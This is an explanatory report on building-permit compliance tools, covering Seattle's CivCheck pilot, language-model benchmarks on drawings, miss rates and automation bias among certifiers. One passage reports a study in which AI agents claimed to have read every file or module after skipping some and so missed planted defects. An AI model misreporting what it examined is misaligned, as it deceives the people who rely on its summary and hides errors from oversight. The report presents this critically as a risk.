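# Trust and over-reliance on automated compliance tools in building design certification

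## Who certifies a design, and what automated compliance tools do

In building design certification, a qualified person signs or seals a statement that a proposed building meets the regulations that apply at its site. Those regulations cover structure, fire safety, access for disabled people, energy use and much else. In most places a builder may not lawfully start until a public authority, or a private body licensed to act in its place, has accepted the design. Traditionally, people have checked designs by reading the drawings alongside a rule book. Researchers have tried to automate this checking since the 1960s, but *The role of machine learning in automated code checking* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2025) still described it as manual and time-consuming in practice.

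Part of the work is now done by *compliance tools*, programs that check a design against building rules and report whether it meets them. The report usually arrives before someone signs, and the signer remains responsible. How much the signer can reasonably rely on the report depends on what they are signing, the rule being checked and the tool.

### From design to permit

Suppose an owner wants to build six flats on three storeys in an American city. An architect lays out the building, checks the layout against the rules on exits, corridors, stairs and accessibility, and seals the architectural drawings. A structural engineer sizes the foundations, floors and frame, calculates whether they can carry the loads, and seals a separate set of drawings. Under US licensing rules, an engineer may seal only work that was under his or her *responsible charge*, meaning direct control; the rules for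 architects use the similar term *responsible control*. The owner or an agent, often the architect, signs the application and files it with the drawings at the city's building department.

At the building department, an intake clerk checks whether the package is complete. A *plan examiner* then checks the drawings against the code on the department's behalf and sends back a list of corrections. The designers revise and resubmit. Each round is called a review cycle, and even a small project may need several before the examiner approves the drawings and the department issues the permit. During construction, a building inspector compares the work on site with the approved drawings and finally signs the approval that lets people move in. Some countries, including Australia and England, allow private certifiers to do the examiner's and inspector's work on many buildings.

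The word *certifier* covers anyone who states, by signature, seal or approval, that a design meets building regulations, whether they are an architect, engineer, examiner, inspector or private certifier. *Sign-off* means making that statement and taking responsibility for it.

None of these people checks everything. The engineer takes spans and room uses from the architect's drawings, and the architect takes beam depths from the engineer and seldom recalculates them. An examiner with a long queue will often look for the engineer's seal and check a few critical items instead of repeating the calculations. The inspector compares the building with the approved drawings, so if the examiner passed a violation in those drawings, the builder can follow them and still pass inspection. The owner, the lender and eventually the tenants rely on the permit.

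A designer in a hurry may also rely on the examiner to catch mistakes, while the examiner assumes that someone has already read a sealed drawing carefully. This confusion predates the software. Judith Hackitt's 2018 review for the British government, which followed the Grenfell Tower fire in London, criticised unclear responsibilities and poor quality assurance. Yamusa, Dauda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated compliance checking in the AEC industry*, cite her findings as a reason to move towards digital checking.

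### Rules that fix a number and rules that fix a result

A *prescriptive rule* sets a measurable requirement, such as "The corridor serving these flats must be at least 44 inches wide." Two examiners with the same drawing should agree on whether the corridor complies. A program should reach the same result if it correctly identifies the corridor walls and subtracts the handrail only when the rule requires it.

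A *performance-based rule* states a result and leaves the designer to show that the design achieves it. For example, England's Building Regulations require a means of escape from fire that people can use safely and effectively whenever they need it. To show this for the six flats, a designer might cite a protected staircase and short travel distances, or sprinklers and a calculation of how smoke would spread. The examiner has to judge whether the argument is sound, because no single measurement can show that the design complies.

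Drawing on earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, Alnuzha and Bloch class performance-based regulation as intentional ambiguity. They distinguish it from unintentional ambiguity, such as vague drafting, words with several meanings and provisions that omit necessary information. Better drafting could in principle remove the unintentional kind, but removing the intentional kind would make the rule prescriptive and take away the freedom that the rule-makers meant to give. Alnuzha and Bloch suggest that automated methods of interpreting rules may have concentrated on the simpler sentences of the codes because ambiguous text is difficult to interpret.

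### Three kinds of compliance tool

Rule checkers run on a building information model, a three-dimensional digital model in which a door or a wall is an object with properties such as width, material and fire rating. Programmers translate the building code into rules, and the program prepares the model's data, applies the rules and issues a report. Solibri, which Alnuzha and Bloch count among the most advanced applications, comes with a large library of rules. They note that users cannot read the rules in plain form or fully see the logic behind a result, and that changing a rule set takes programming skill and the vendor's help. They also note that models tend to lack information that a check needs. Somebody has to enter a door's fire rating before any program can test it, so part of the labour moves from the checker to whoever builds the model. Designers are the natural users because they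 have the model and can check it before submission. An examiner can use a rule checker only where the authority accepts models as well as drawings.

Drawing-reading systems work from the sheets that a small project would normally submit, often as PDF files. The software recognises walls, doors, dimensions and labels, then applies fixed rules to what it has recognised, so a misread drawing can produce a wrong result even when the rule is correct. Applicants typically encounter these systems at pre-screening, before a package reaches the plan examiner, though an examiner may also run one during review.

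Language-model assistants interpret the building code itself. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and can answer questions in ordinary words. At the sketch stage, the architect of the six flats might ask one whether the building needs a second staircase and get an interpretation of the relevant provisions. An applicant could ask the same question before filing, as could a plan examiner during a review. With the other two kinds of tool, a programmer decided in advance what the rule meant, and someone could have tested that interpretation. A language model produces its interpretation only when someone asks. According to Alnuzha and Bloch, machine learning, which includes language models, is more flexible than hard-coded rules but brings more uncertainty to decisions that matter for a permit. They see promise in hybrids that combine fixed rules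 with learned models.

A product may already be such a hybrid, and a city can't tell from the label "AI" on a contract which kind it has bought. *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (Sequeira, August 2026) reports that Vincent Scipione, chief information officer of Syracuse, New York, told the news service Stateline that his city would question vendors about the algorithms involved and what they would handle.

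### Completeness and compliance

Many of the tools that cities are now buying check whether an application is complete, rather than whether the design complies with the code. A completeness screen checks that the package contains items such as the stair section, the energy form and the engineer's calculations, while a compliance check tests whether the stair in that section meets the code. Louisville, Kentucky, is testing a completeness screen that uses property records, mapping data and local permit requirements to find missing items before a reviewer opens the file. According to Sequeira, Honolulu's tool, CivCheck, both flags missing information and checks applications against local codes. Seattle, which piloted CivCheck, scored its accuracy on the two tasks separately.

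Completeness screening and compliance checking are worth keeping separate because their errors have different consequences. If a screening tool wrongly marks a package as complete, the examiner will probably notice the missing sheet and the applicant will lose some days. If a compliance tool wrongly marks a staircase as compliant, the error can remain in the finished building. An applicant who sees "ready for review" may also take it to mean that the design has passed.

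### How far adoption has gone

Sequeira's reporting gives a rough map of the United States in the summer of 2026.

| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| Honolulu | Uses CivCheck to pre-screen applications |
| Baltimore, Denver, Los Angeles | Recently launched tools |
| Everett (Washington), Lebanon (New Hampshire), Naples (Florida) | Following the larger cities |
| Harris County, Texas | Committed $750,000 to a program |
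| Louisville | Testing with a small group of builders; no public launch |
| Seattle | Completed a pilot; not ready for full adoption |
| Syracuse, Coeur d'Alene (Idaho), Mobile (Alabama), Richland (Washington) | Applied for federal grants |

CivCheck told Stateline that it was working with more than 20 cities, at stages from pilot to full use. The American Planning Association has counted over 70 state and local uses of AI across all planning functions, 13 of them in zoning and development. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of American local governments that issue permits.

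Honolulu has the most striking results. According to the city, pre-screening cut the average number of review cycles for one- and two-family homes from 3.4 to 1.4. The city and the vendor both reported that applications screened by CivCheck averaged 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for those that were not, and that average time in the permitting process fell from 73 days to 32.5. The tool may not explain all of this improvement. Applicants who used it may have differed from those who did not, and the city was overhauling its whole permitting platform in the same period (a change that staff overwhelmingly disliked, according to an anonymous survey). Corrections fall when drawings get better, but they would also fall if examiners looked less hard at drawings that a tool had already passed, and the figures do not include violations that went undetected.

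Officials in Honolulu and Louisville told Stateline that their staff remain in charge of decisions, as did Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of Clariti Software, which owns CivCheck. He described the product as a fact-checker and said that if it makes a mistake, the planner has to vet the information properly. This arrangement assumes that planners still check the tool's output.

Federal money has begun to arrive, though less than headlines suggest. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on 11 July 2026, according to the law firm Nutter's advisory, *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Attempts to Pave the Way*. It did so without the president's signature (Halaschak, 2026, *Landmark housing affordability legislation becomes law without Trump's signature*). Sequeira describes the Act's Innovation Fund as $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting. Housing bodies describe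 the fund more broadly. The National Council of State Housing Agencies, in *Unpacking the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), presents it as flexible money for community infrastructure and housing, and the National League of Cities (2026) presents it as a competitive grant for places whose housing supply has grown faster. Neither summary mentions permitting software.

The $200 million is authorized for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2031, but an authorization only permits Congress to spend and does not provide funds. NAHRO's *Senate THUD Subcommittee Releases FY 2027 Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee released its text of the 2027 housing funding bill in November 2026, so the annual bill still had most of the legislative process ahead of it.

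The grant that does pay for compliance tools is separate and much smaller. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) offered about $3 million from a 2025 appropriation in a notice of funding opportunity, *Automated Permitting Systems Demonstration NOFO* (2026). HUD planned six awards of between $300,000 and $1.5 million and expected to make them on 31 August 2026. The money can cover software, hardware, staff and training for systems that perform completeness checks, "automated code screening" or both. Each recipient must report processing times, review cycles, resubmissions and staff involvement before and after adopting the software. These figures will show whether permits move faster, but they don't measure how many violations the software misses. Washington State has also given eight local governments, including Bellevue and Tacoma, grants for permitting technology, according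 to Seattle DJC's *Local governments win state grants to speed housing permitting*.

Governments elsewhere started earlier, mostly with building models. Singapore had an automated plan-checking system, CORENET e-PlanCheck, by 2005, and its developers built a software library, FORNAX, to supply information that ordinary models lacked. In 2021, the Chinese city of Nanjing announced the first building consent in Jiangsu Province based on a building information model. *Lessons Learned on Adopting Automated Compliance Checking in the AEC Industry* (2023) cites both cases. The study, which drew on interviews with 20 experts from eight countries, concluded that the industry still did not use automated checking widely and that adoption depended heavily on government funding, policies and incentives. These findings date from 2023, and an early start does not show how many permits pass through such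 systems today.

### Over-reliance, automation bias and distrust

A compliance tool can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is a breach of the rules that the tool, or a human reviewer, passes as compliant. An *unnecessary flag* is a compliant item that the tool reports as a breach. The *miss rate* is the number of missed violations divided by the number of real violations in the design. Dividing by real violations rather than by total checks can make a large difference. Suppose a tool makes 200 checks on the six flats, the design contains 10 real violations, and the tool passes 3 of them while judging everything else correctly. The tool is right on 197 of 200 checks, or 98.5%, but its miss rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%.

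Nobody knows the true number of violations on a live project, so nobody can calculate the miss rate directly. One way to estimate it is to place known violations, called *seeded errors*, in the review material and check whether reviewers find them.

*Over-reliance* means accepting a tool's output on an item more often than the tool's reliability on that item justifies. A certifier who accepts a tool's corridor widths without measuring them may be acting sensibly if the tool has a long record of getting widths right, but may be over-relying on it by extending the same trust to its assessment of an unusual escape route. *Automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. Another is lack of time, and a certifier short of time may know that the check was inadequate.

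Automation bias produces two kinds of error, whose names come from research on aircraft cockpits. In an *omission error*, the person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the report on the six flats does not flag the bedroom windows, so the examiner does not check them and misses one that is too small to climb out of. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong output, even where other evidence contradicts it. For example, the report lists the distance from the furthest flat to the exit as compliant, and the examiner accepts this even though their own rough measurement is longer. Designers can also make a commission error by altering a sound staircase because the software flagged it unnecessarily.

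A compliance report that flags no problems is hard to interpret. If it does not flag the windows, the tool may have tested them and found them large enough, or it may have no rule about windows at all. The certifier cannot tell which unless the report lists what the tool checked.

The opposite failing is unjustified distrust, in which an examiner rejects or redoes a tool's output more often than its errors warrant. An examiner who has checked dozens of unnecessary flags may start dismissing all of them, including any correct ones. Manual review is a poor alternative, since Yamusa and colleagues link it to inaccuracy, high cost and delay. A tool with a known miss rate on corridor widths may still find more violations than a tired examiner with a scale ruler. In that case, ignoring the tool lets through violations it had already flagged.

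## How a tool reaches a verdict, and how often it is wrong

A compliance tool's miss rate can be low for corridor widths and high for escape windows because some rules make the steps to a verdict harder. The tool reads the drawing or model, extracts values from it, selects the applicable rule and edition, applies the rule and reports the result. A mistake at any step can turn a violation into a pass. If each of the five steps goes right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, all five go right only about 90% of the time.

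### The steps, followed through one window

American residential codes generally require an upstairs bedroom in a townhouse to have a window or door through which the occupants can escape a fire. The model code that most states adapt sets a minimum size for the window's *clear opening*, the space left when someone opens it normally from inside. For an upstairs room, the opening must have an area of at least 5.7 square feet, a height of at least 24 inches and a width of at least 20 inches. States and cities amend the model code, so a certifier has to confirm the figures in the local edition.

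The window schedule, a table in the drawings that lists every window, gives the size of this one as 36 by 48 inches, or 12 square feet, which is more than twice the minimum. But only the lower half slides open. Without the frame, the opening is about 33 inches wide and 21 inches high, or 4.8 square feet, so the window fails on both area and height. Raising the sash another three inches would satisfy the height rule, but the area would still be too small at 5.5 square feet.

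A program that works from PDF sheets must first find the windows, which architects draw in different ways. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent symbols, missing room labels and degraded scans among the obstacles to automatic reading. It also cites a test in which leading methods performed poorly on plans showing several apartments, compared with plans of single ones, which matters for a building like the six flats. If the program misses the bedroom's only window, it may report that the room has no escape opening, and the designer will soon spot the mistake. If it instead checks only the windows it has found, the undersized window will not appear in the report.

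A program that checks a building information model does not have to do this search, but the model's data may still be incomplete or wrong. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the manual preparation needed as slow and prone to error.

After finding the window, the program needs the dimensions of its clear opening. The listed 36 and 48 inches are the dimensions of the whole window unit, and a program that multiplies them will report that the window passes by a wide margin. The clear opening may appear only in the manufacturer's data. If it appears nowhere in the package, the program has to infer it from the type of window. The type matters because a side-hinged window of the same listed size would open across most of its frame and could easily comply.

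Measuring from the drawn lines brings its own errors. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) proposes a system for structural plans that tries to limit them. Fixed geometric code supplies all the coordinates. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) interprets symbols and notes, but it can change the result only through a closed list of operations. The paper cites a benchmark of low-level visual tasks, similar to counting intersections and parallel lines, on which four such models averaged 58%.

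To select the rule, the program needs facts that the drawing may not state plainly. It must establish that the room is a bedroom, though the architect may have labelled it "study", and that it is upstairs, because the model code accepts 5 square feet for an opening at ground level. It must also pick the right code. A townhouse usually falls under the residential code, while the six flats would fall under the code for larger buildings. The edition, local amendments and units can also change which limit applies. *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a limit of 25,000 square feet in an American energy standard becomes 2,300 square metres in the metric version, although the exact conversion is about 2,323. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore over the metric limit but under the limit in square feet.

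Applying the rule is usually the easy part for a computer, provided the programmer encoded all of it. If the programmer included the area requirement but forgot the height requirement, a clear opening 40 inches wide and 21 inches high would pass because its area is 5.8 square feet, even though it is three inches below the minimum height. Unlike a misread drawing, which affects one project, a faulty rule affects every project until someone corrects it.

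Finally, the report may not show how the tool reached its verdict. "Escape window: pass" gives the certifier nothing to check. If the report also included the measurement and its source, as in "Pass, 12.0 square feet, from window schedule", anyone who remembered that the rule concerns the clear opening could spot the mistake.

AI agents, which are language models that can open files and run programs, may also misstate in their reports what they examined. The evidence comes from software and computer infrastructure rather than buildings. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that opened 78 of 100 files and then reported reading them all. One of the 22 unopened files held the only planted defect. In another case, an agent reported reading all 221 modules of a program after leaving 46 unopened, and it missed a defect in one of those 46. These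 individual cases don't give an error rate for building review, but an agent could make the same mistake with a permit package of a hundred sheets, and a certifier who read only its summary could not detect it.

### Seattle's pilot

The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* is unusual in publishing figures for a commercial tool tested on real permit applications. The pilot ran from March to October 2025, outside the city's live permitting system. CivCheck's employees loaded the applications, and city staff examined the results. Roughly 40 staff had access, and at least 14 actively participated.

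CivCheck uses AI to turn documents such as PDF plans into structured data, then checks that data with fixed logic. The city limited the test to smaller homes, such as houses, townhouses and backyard cottages. It included 34 completeness checks and 67 compliance checks that participants thought a program could assess. Twenty of the compliance checks concerned zoning, and the other 47 came from the residential code, including checks on hallway widths, stairs, smoke alarms and the dimensions of escape windows. Only two were listed as "structural". They concerned design criteria and foundation drainage, and the tool did not check whether a beam could carry its load.

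For the completeness test, the city took 29 applications that its staff had recently screened by hand. The staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending applications back, 35 of which fell outside CivCheck's 34 configured checks. CivCheck found 48 of the remaining 55, or 87% of the problems the vendor had configured it to find. Those 48 were 53% of all 90 reasons, which indicates how much of the screeners' work the tool could replace.

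CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey. The city would normally have required one in all four cases, but the screeners had used their discretion to waive it. One site had steep slopes, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement, and the screener had confirmed with the geotechnical team that the slopes did not matter. The tool applied the written rule correctly, but following its flag would have made the applicant pay for an unnecessary survey.

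The compliance test covered 57 applications then in plan review. Reviewers did their normal review first and then looked at CivCheck's pass or fail for each check, so the tool's verdict could not influence what they looked for. (The later section on why professionals accept a tool's verdict covers how seeing the verdict first may affect attention.) Across 1,262 checks, CivCheck's verdict matched the reviewer's final decision 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of checks the tool passed something the reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it flagged something the reviewer approved.

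The city calls the 6.4% a "false positive rate" and the 1.9% a "false negative rate". It counts a pass as a positive, so its false positives are missed violations and its false negatives are unnecessary flags. Readers used to medical tests may reverse the two, since in medicine a false positive is a false alarm. Both percentages are shares of all 1,262 checks, rather than of violations or compliant items alone. They come to about 81 missed violations, or 1.4 per application, and about 24 unnecessary flags.

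### Why 92% agreement does not give the miss rate

Seattle's figures include about 81 missed violations but not the total number of real violations, which is needed to calculate the miss rate. If *v* is the share of checks on which the reviewer found a violation, the miss rate is 6.4% divided by *v*. The table gives the miss rate for three plausible values of *v*. Its last column shows how often a program would have agreed with the reviewers if it had passed every item.

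| Share of checks with a real violation | Real violations | Found by the tool | Missed | Miss rate | Agreement from passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 45 | 81 | 64% | 90% |
| 15% | 189 | 108 | 81 | 43% | 85% |
| 20% | 252 | 171 | 81 | 32% | 80% |

So a tool that agrees with reviewers 92% of the time could miss a third of the violations or nearly two thirds of them. If violations were as rare as 10%, the tool agreed with reviewers less than two percentage points more often than a program that passed everything would have. One small-business owner told the city's interviewers that they would start to question the tool's suggestions if it was not 80% accurate, but a program that passed everything would meet that standard in every row of the table.

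An appendix to the city's report gives a rough idea of which row is nearest. It lists how often each kind of error occurred in a sample of the applications, and the counts add up to just under 120. The percentages imply a sample of 12 zoning reviews and 18 reviews against the residential code. If all the configured checks had applied each time, there would have been 1,086 of them, and errors would have made up about 11%. Many checks would not have applied, since a house without a garage needs no garage checks, so the true share in that sample was probably higher. That would put the miss rate below 60%, but how far below is a guess. The sample covers at most 30 of the 57 applications, and the appendix counts missing information together with breaches of the code. It does show that problems with escape windows occur in practice, since two of the 18 residential-code reviews found a problem with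 bedroom or attic escapes, and one found a problem with the dimensions of the opening.

A certifier about to sign may care more about the chance that a particular "pass" is wrong. That chance barely depends on the unknown share. It is 81 out of 1,193 passes (6.8%) in the top row of the table and 81 out of 1,067 (7.6%) in the bottom row. These figures are averages across all the rules, and the city did not publish results for each one. Some of the 67 checks may have been almost perfect, and others may have produced most of the wrong passes.

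The 87% result for intake and the 92% result for plan review measure different things. At intake, CivCheck caught 87% of the faults that staff had found, so it missed 13%. The plan review figure is a share of all checks, most of which concerned compliant items. Whichever row of the table is used, CivCheck missed a much larger proportion of code violations than of missing documents.

The City of Seattle also presents a simpler measure of agreement, which overstates how often reviewers agreed with the tool. Reviewers could send feedback when they thought a verdict was wrong or unclear, and they did so on 86 checks. The report counts the other 1,176 as implied agreement. The published error rates imply about 105 disagreements, so even if all 86 comments were objections, at least 19 verdicts that conflicted with the reviewer's decision drew no comment. Busy reviewers may not bother to correct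 a pilot system. An office that judges its tool by counting complaints is likely to overestimate the tool in the same way.

The test treated reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, so a violation that both the reviewer and the tool missed counted as agreement. The true miss rate is higher than the table suggests if there were many such violations, and lower if reviewers sometimes demanded unnecessary corrections. CivCheck also adjusted its checks during the pilot to match the reviewers' interpretations, and its results improved, so the overall figure of 91.7% combines earlier and later versions. The final version may score higher, but it was tuned to these reviewers, and the city reports no separate test on applications that weren't used for tuning.

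The city projected the time savings from assumptions rather than measuring them. The median application in the intake sample took 54.5 days to pass intake screening. The city estimated that this would have fallen to 29 days with the pilot's 34 checks and to eight days if a tool could automate every intake check. The "46-day reduction" in the report's summary comes from the second estimate. For plan review, the city modelled a fall from 161 days to 146, or to 117 if the tool removed an entire review cycle. All these estimates assume that, before filing, applicants would correct every error the tool found.

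Seattle recommended a larger pilot, limited to completeness screening. It judged the benefit for plan review harder to predict and warned that applicants would need careful guidance on what an automated compliance check covered. The recommendation fits the error figures, although the city gave time savings and complexity as its main reasons.

### Tests of language models

CivCheck uses AI mainly for reading. Other products and research systems let a language model do more of the compliance check, and researchers have tested the abilities this would require. Most of these tests cover only one part of the check, and none of those described here measures how many code violations a model misses in a complete set of permit drawings.

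Models are good at reading the text on a drawing but much worse at reading the symbols. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 120 floor plans and asked them to count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets. The prompt included detailed counting rules, such as counting adjoining windows with no gap between them as one. The table shows how often three leading models gave exactly the right number.

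| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% |

Kondratenko and colleagues think the difference arises because bedrooms and toilets usually have a written label, while doors and windows are mostly lines and arcs. In a separate set of 192 questions about 21 drawings, the better models answered between 70% and 95% of the text-reading questions correctly. Counts had to be exact, so answering 14 windows instead of 15 was a failure. That strictness is appropriate for the escape rule, because the missed window may be the one that is too small. The researchers also chose clear plans, so results could be worse on poor scans. But these models date from late 2025, and newer ones may count better.

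The information a check needs is often spread across several sheets. In the townhouse, the plan shows where the window is, the schedule gives its size and an elevation shows how it opens. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 196 tasks of this kind, using real documents from public construction projects. Experts altered the documents to create known faults, such as a reference to a detail that does not exist or a changed value in a specification. These are seeded errors in this report's terms, though they are coordination mistakes between documents rather than breaches of a building code.

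The agents often failed because they could not find the right sheet or detail. When the researchers supplied software that had already extracted the text, layout and cross-references, average scores rose by 32 percentage points on technical questions about details and by 21 points on finding conflicts between drawings and specifications. The average fell by almost four points on judging whether a note correctly described the element its arrow pointed to. Three of the four authors work at Nomic, which makes the software, and each agent attempted each task only once. The gains need independent confirmation, but they suggest that when a tool gets a check wrong, the cause may be its document search more than its grasp of the rule.

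*MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) used 1,212 questions about figures in architecture and civil engineering research papers, each of which required combining visual evidence with an engineering principle. GPT-5.5 answered 51.7% correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 51.1%, while a panel of architects and engineers averaged 94.6%. More than a third of the failures came from combining evidence and principles wrongly, rather than from misreading the figure.

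The way the researchers selected the questions probably exaggerates this gap. They removed questions that were easy for models by discarding any that a model had solved in at least five of eight trials with the figures in view. They also removed questions that experts would dispute by keeping only those that three professionals unanimously accepted. The scores are good evidence that some problems were still hard for the models available on 1 July 2026, but they do not show how often those models would be wrong about the ordinary rules in a permit application.

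A language model can also work in advance, converting a regulation into a program that a person then completes and tests. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared models on this task in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, using material from a project in which people had turned Singapore's fire, drainage and other building rules into working programs. A model received the text of a rule and had to produce an outline of the program, which named and arranged its parts but left out the detailed instructions inside them.

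One of the researchers' measures, the Jaccard distance, compares the parts in the model's outline with those in the human outline. If the human outline contains A, B and C and the model's contains A, B and D, they share two of four distinct parts, so the distance is 0.5. The scale runs from 0 for identical outlines to 1 for outlines with nothing in common. On 68 test rules, a small model the researchers had trained for the purpose scored 0.71. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.92 and GPT-5.2 about 0.95, even with one or two similar examples in the prompt.

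The test shows that a programmer would have had more to rewrite when starting from the larger, general models' outlines, but not that those models got 92% or 95% of the rules wrong. The small model had learned from 664 examples from the same project and so had picked up its naming habits, whereas a general model could have arranged the same logic sensibly under other names. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured structure rather than whether the finished program would give correct verdicts, and an outline that matches perfectly can still end up with the wrong minimum for an escape window.

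### Fixed rules compared with retrieval

A buyer's most important choice is often between a fixed-rule engine and *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches the building code for relevant passages and a language model composes an answer from them. Wan and colleagues compared the two by asking how much lighting power the American standard ASHRAE 90.1-2022 allows for a 500-square-metre bank. The correct answer was 3,019 watts.

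Different language models returned 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. Some of the wrong answers came from the wrong table. The standard has one table of allowances for ordinary designs and another, in an appendix, for rating a building's overall performance, and the larger models often used the one in the appendix. The researchers suggest this is because online examples, and therefore the models' training data, deal more often with performance ratings. A designer who relied on the 7,585-watt answer could install two and a half times the permitted lighting and believe it complied. The answer would also look well supported, because it would cite a real table from the right standard.

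The researchers then connected a language model to COMcheck, a US Department of Energy program that contains the standard's rules in fixed form. The language model turned the question into a building type, a floor area and an edition, and COMcheck did the calculation, which gave 3,019 watts every time. The test used only one question, so it can't establish a general error rate, but it does show that settling the interpretation in advance can make the answers consistent.

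A fixed-rule tool such as COMcheck can check only what its programmers have encoded, and it cannot assess a design against a performance-based rule that depends on an argument about smoke and escape. Updating a fixed engine also takes programming work, whereas a retrieval system can use a new edition as soon as someone loads the text. Wan and colleagues therefore favour combining the two, with retrieval for exploring and explaining the rules and a fixed engine for formal verification.

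A fixed engine can miss very few violations under good conditions. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier research system, SNACC, which used language processing to extract rules from the code and formal logic to apply them to data from a building model. On one chapter of the 2009 International Building Code, it found 98.7% of the violations, a miss rate of 1.3%. Of the items it flagged, 87.6% were real violations, so about one flag in eight was false. Both figures are useful to a certifier. Shi and colleagues also cite a system with a review accuracy above 96% on four engineering projects, but that figure, like Seattle's 92%, leaves the miss rate uncertain.

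SNACC's result applies to one chapter and to data already in a model. Seattle's tool also used fixed logic, and it still passed about 81 items that reviewers wanted corrected. Fixed logic guarantees only that the same inputs produce the same verdict. If the input for the bedroom window is 36 by 48 inches, the engine will pass it every time, so running the check again won't reveal an error. Variation between language models has one small advantage, because a user who gets four different answers to the same question at least knows that something is wrong.

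### How consistent are human reviewers?

A certifier deciding whether to use a tool with a 40% miss rate needs to know how it compares with review by people, but there is little evidence on this. Measuring a human miss rate would require planting known errors in a set of plans, or having an independent record of everything that was wrong with them.

Comparing the corrections that different cities request would not settle the matter, because jurisdictions adopt different editions of the building code and amend them, so a correction required in one city could be unnecessary in another.

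Experts differ when they write rules for a computer. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which specialists separately converted building code text into formal logic, and the Jaccard distance between their versions was about 0.63. Much of that may be difference in wording rather than meaning, and the measure is not identical to the one used for the models. Still, a rule engine contains one expert's reading of the code, and another expert might have encoded it differently.

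People can be very accurate in better conditions. The architects and engineers tested by Du and colleagues scored between 89% and 100% in every subject area. But they were answering short questions with agreed answers, whereas an examiner has to decide what to check in a large set of drawings, usually with more applications waiting. Assessing plans at that scale is laborious even for researchers. Gautam and colleagues describe an Australian study in which trained assistants assessed plans covering 10,553 dwellings against up to 122 measures of design quality, and they acknowledge that manual extraction left room for error, inconsistency and differences of interpretation.

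Seattle's report compares CivCheck with the city's reviewers but does not test whether the reviewers agree with one another when given the same drawings. If two reviewers had separately checked the same 57 applications and agreed on 92% of the checks, the tool's disagreements with them might be no more than the usual variation between colleagues. If they had agreed on 99%, most of the 81 wrong passes would be the tool's own errors. Having a second reviewer repeat a sample of the checks would have distinguished these possibilities at modest cost.

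## Why professionals accept a tool's verdict

In Seattle's pilot, roughly seven in every hundred items that CivCheck passed needed correction. Whether such an error reaches the finished building depends on what the certifier does after seeing the "pass". Very few researchers have studied how certifiers respond. The most useful experiments involved students in a flight simulator, airline pilots and physicians, so their results need some adapting before they apply to reviewing building drawings.

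### How trust forms

People can judge a piece of information by its content, its presentation or its source. Suppose the report on the six flats lists the second-floor corridor as 46 inches wide and compliant. An architect judging by content would measure the corridor and look up the minimum, which is the only one of the three approaches that tests the verdict. An architect judging by presentation might notice that the report cites a section number and shows the corridor in colour, and one judging by source might recall that the program was right on the last job, or that the city chose it.

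Teun Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen proposed this division in 2011 as the 3S-model, named for semantic, surface and source features, and tested it on readers of Wikipedia articles. In their account, people need knowledge of the subject to judge by content, and those who lack it rely on presentation or source instead. A well-presented answer can then mislead them, as the 7,585-watt answer to the lighting question could have.

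Lehoczky, García and Gade (2022), in *Adapting the 3S-Model for Investigating Trust in ARC Solutions*, used the model to study trust in automated rule checking (ARC) among building professionals in Denmark. Participants answered questions about their background and then looked at one screenshot from the rule checker Solibri. In it, a plug-in had flagged a hallway in a sample building as narrower than the 1.3-metre minimum in the Danish Building Regulations. Some participants saw an extract from the regulation beside the screenshot, some saw the extract with a description of the check, the data it needed and its settings, and the rest saw only the settings. The researchers then asked participants whether they trusted the information, and why.

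Of the 135 participants, 73 gave usable responses and 35 gave reasons that the researchers could classify. Seventeen of those 35 relied on content, ten on source and eight on presentation.

Participants' earlier experience of Solibri, good or bad, did not significantly affect whether they trusted the result. Among the 29 who had a definite opinion of the software, the p-value was 0.30, meaning a link at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if opinion made no difference. The p-value fell as the researchers narrowed the sample to people who knew Solibri better, reaching 0.08 for the final 16. Lehoczky and colleagues see a possible tendency in this result, but 16 people are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

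The extra information also had no significant effect on which of the three grounds people gave for their judgement (p = 0.73). The test did not measure whether the information made them trust the tool more or less.

The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance, because the hallway was too narrow and participants who trusted the tool's flag were right to. It also measured stated trust in a still picture, and participants had no drawings to check and nothing to sign. None of them saw the tool wrongly pass a design, which is the dangerous error in plan review.

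Participants on average rated their confidence in the Danish regulations low, though this was an incidental finding. Lehoczky and colleagues suggest that professionals do not need to memorise rules they can easily look up. If so, a designer has to find the rule before judging a verdict by its content, and a busy designer has a reason to skip that step. They also draw on earlier Danish research to suggest that many construction specialists would find it too much work to examine a checker's inner workings, and would instead trust the developer or the authority that introduced it. An American applicant, for example, could easily assume that the city must have tested the tool before buying it.

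### What a ready answer does to checking

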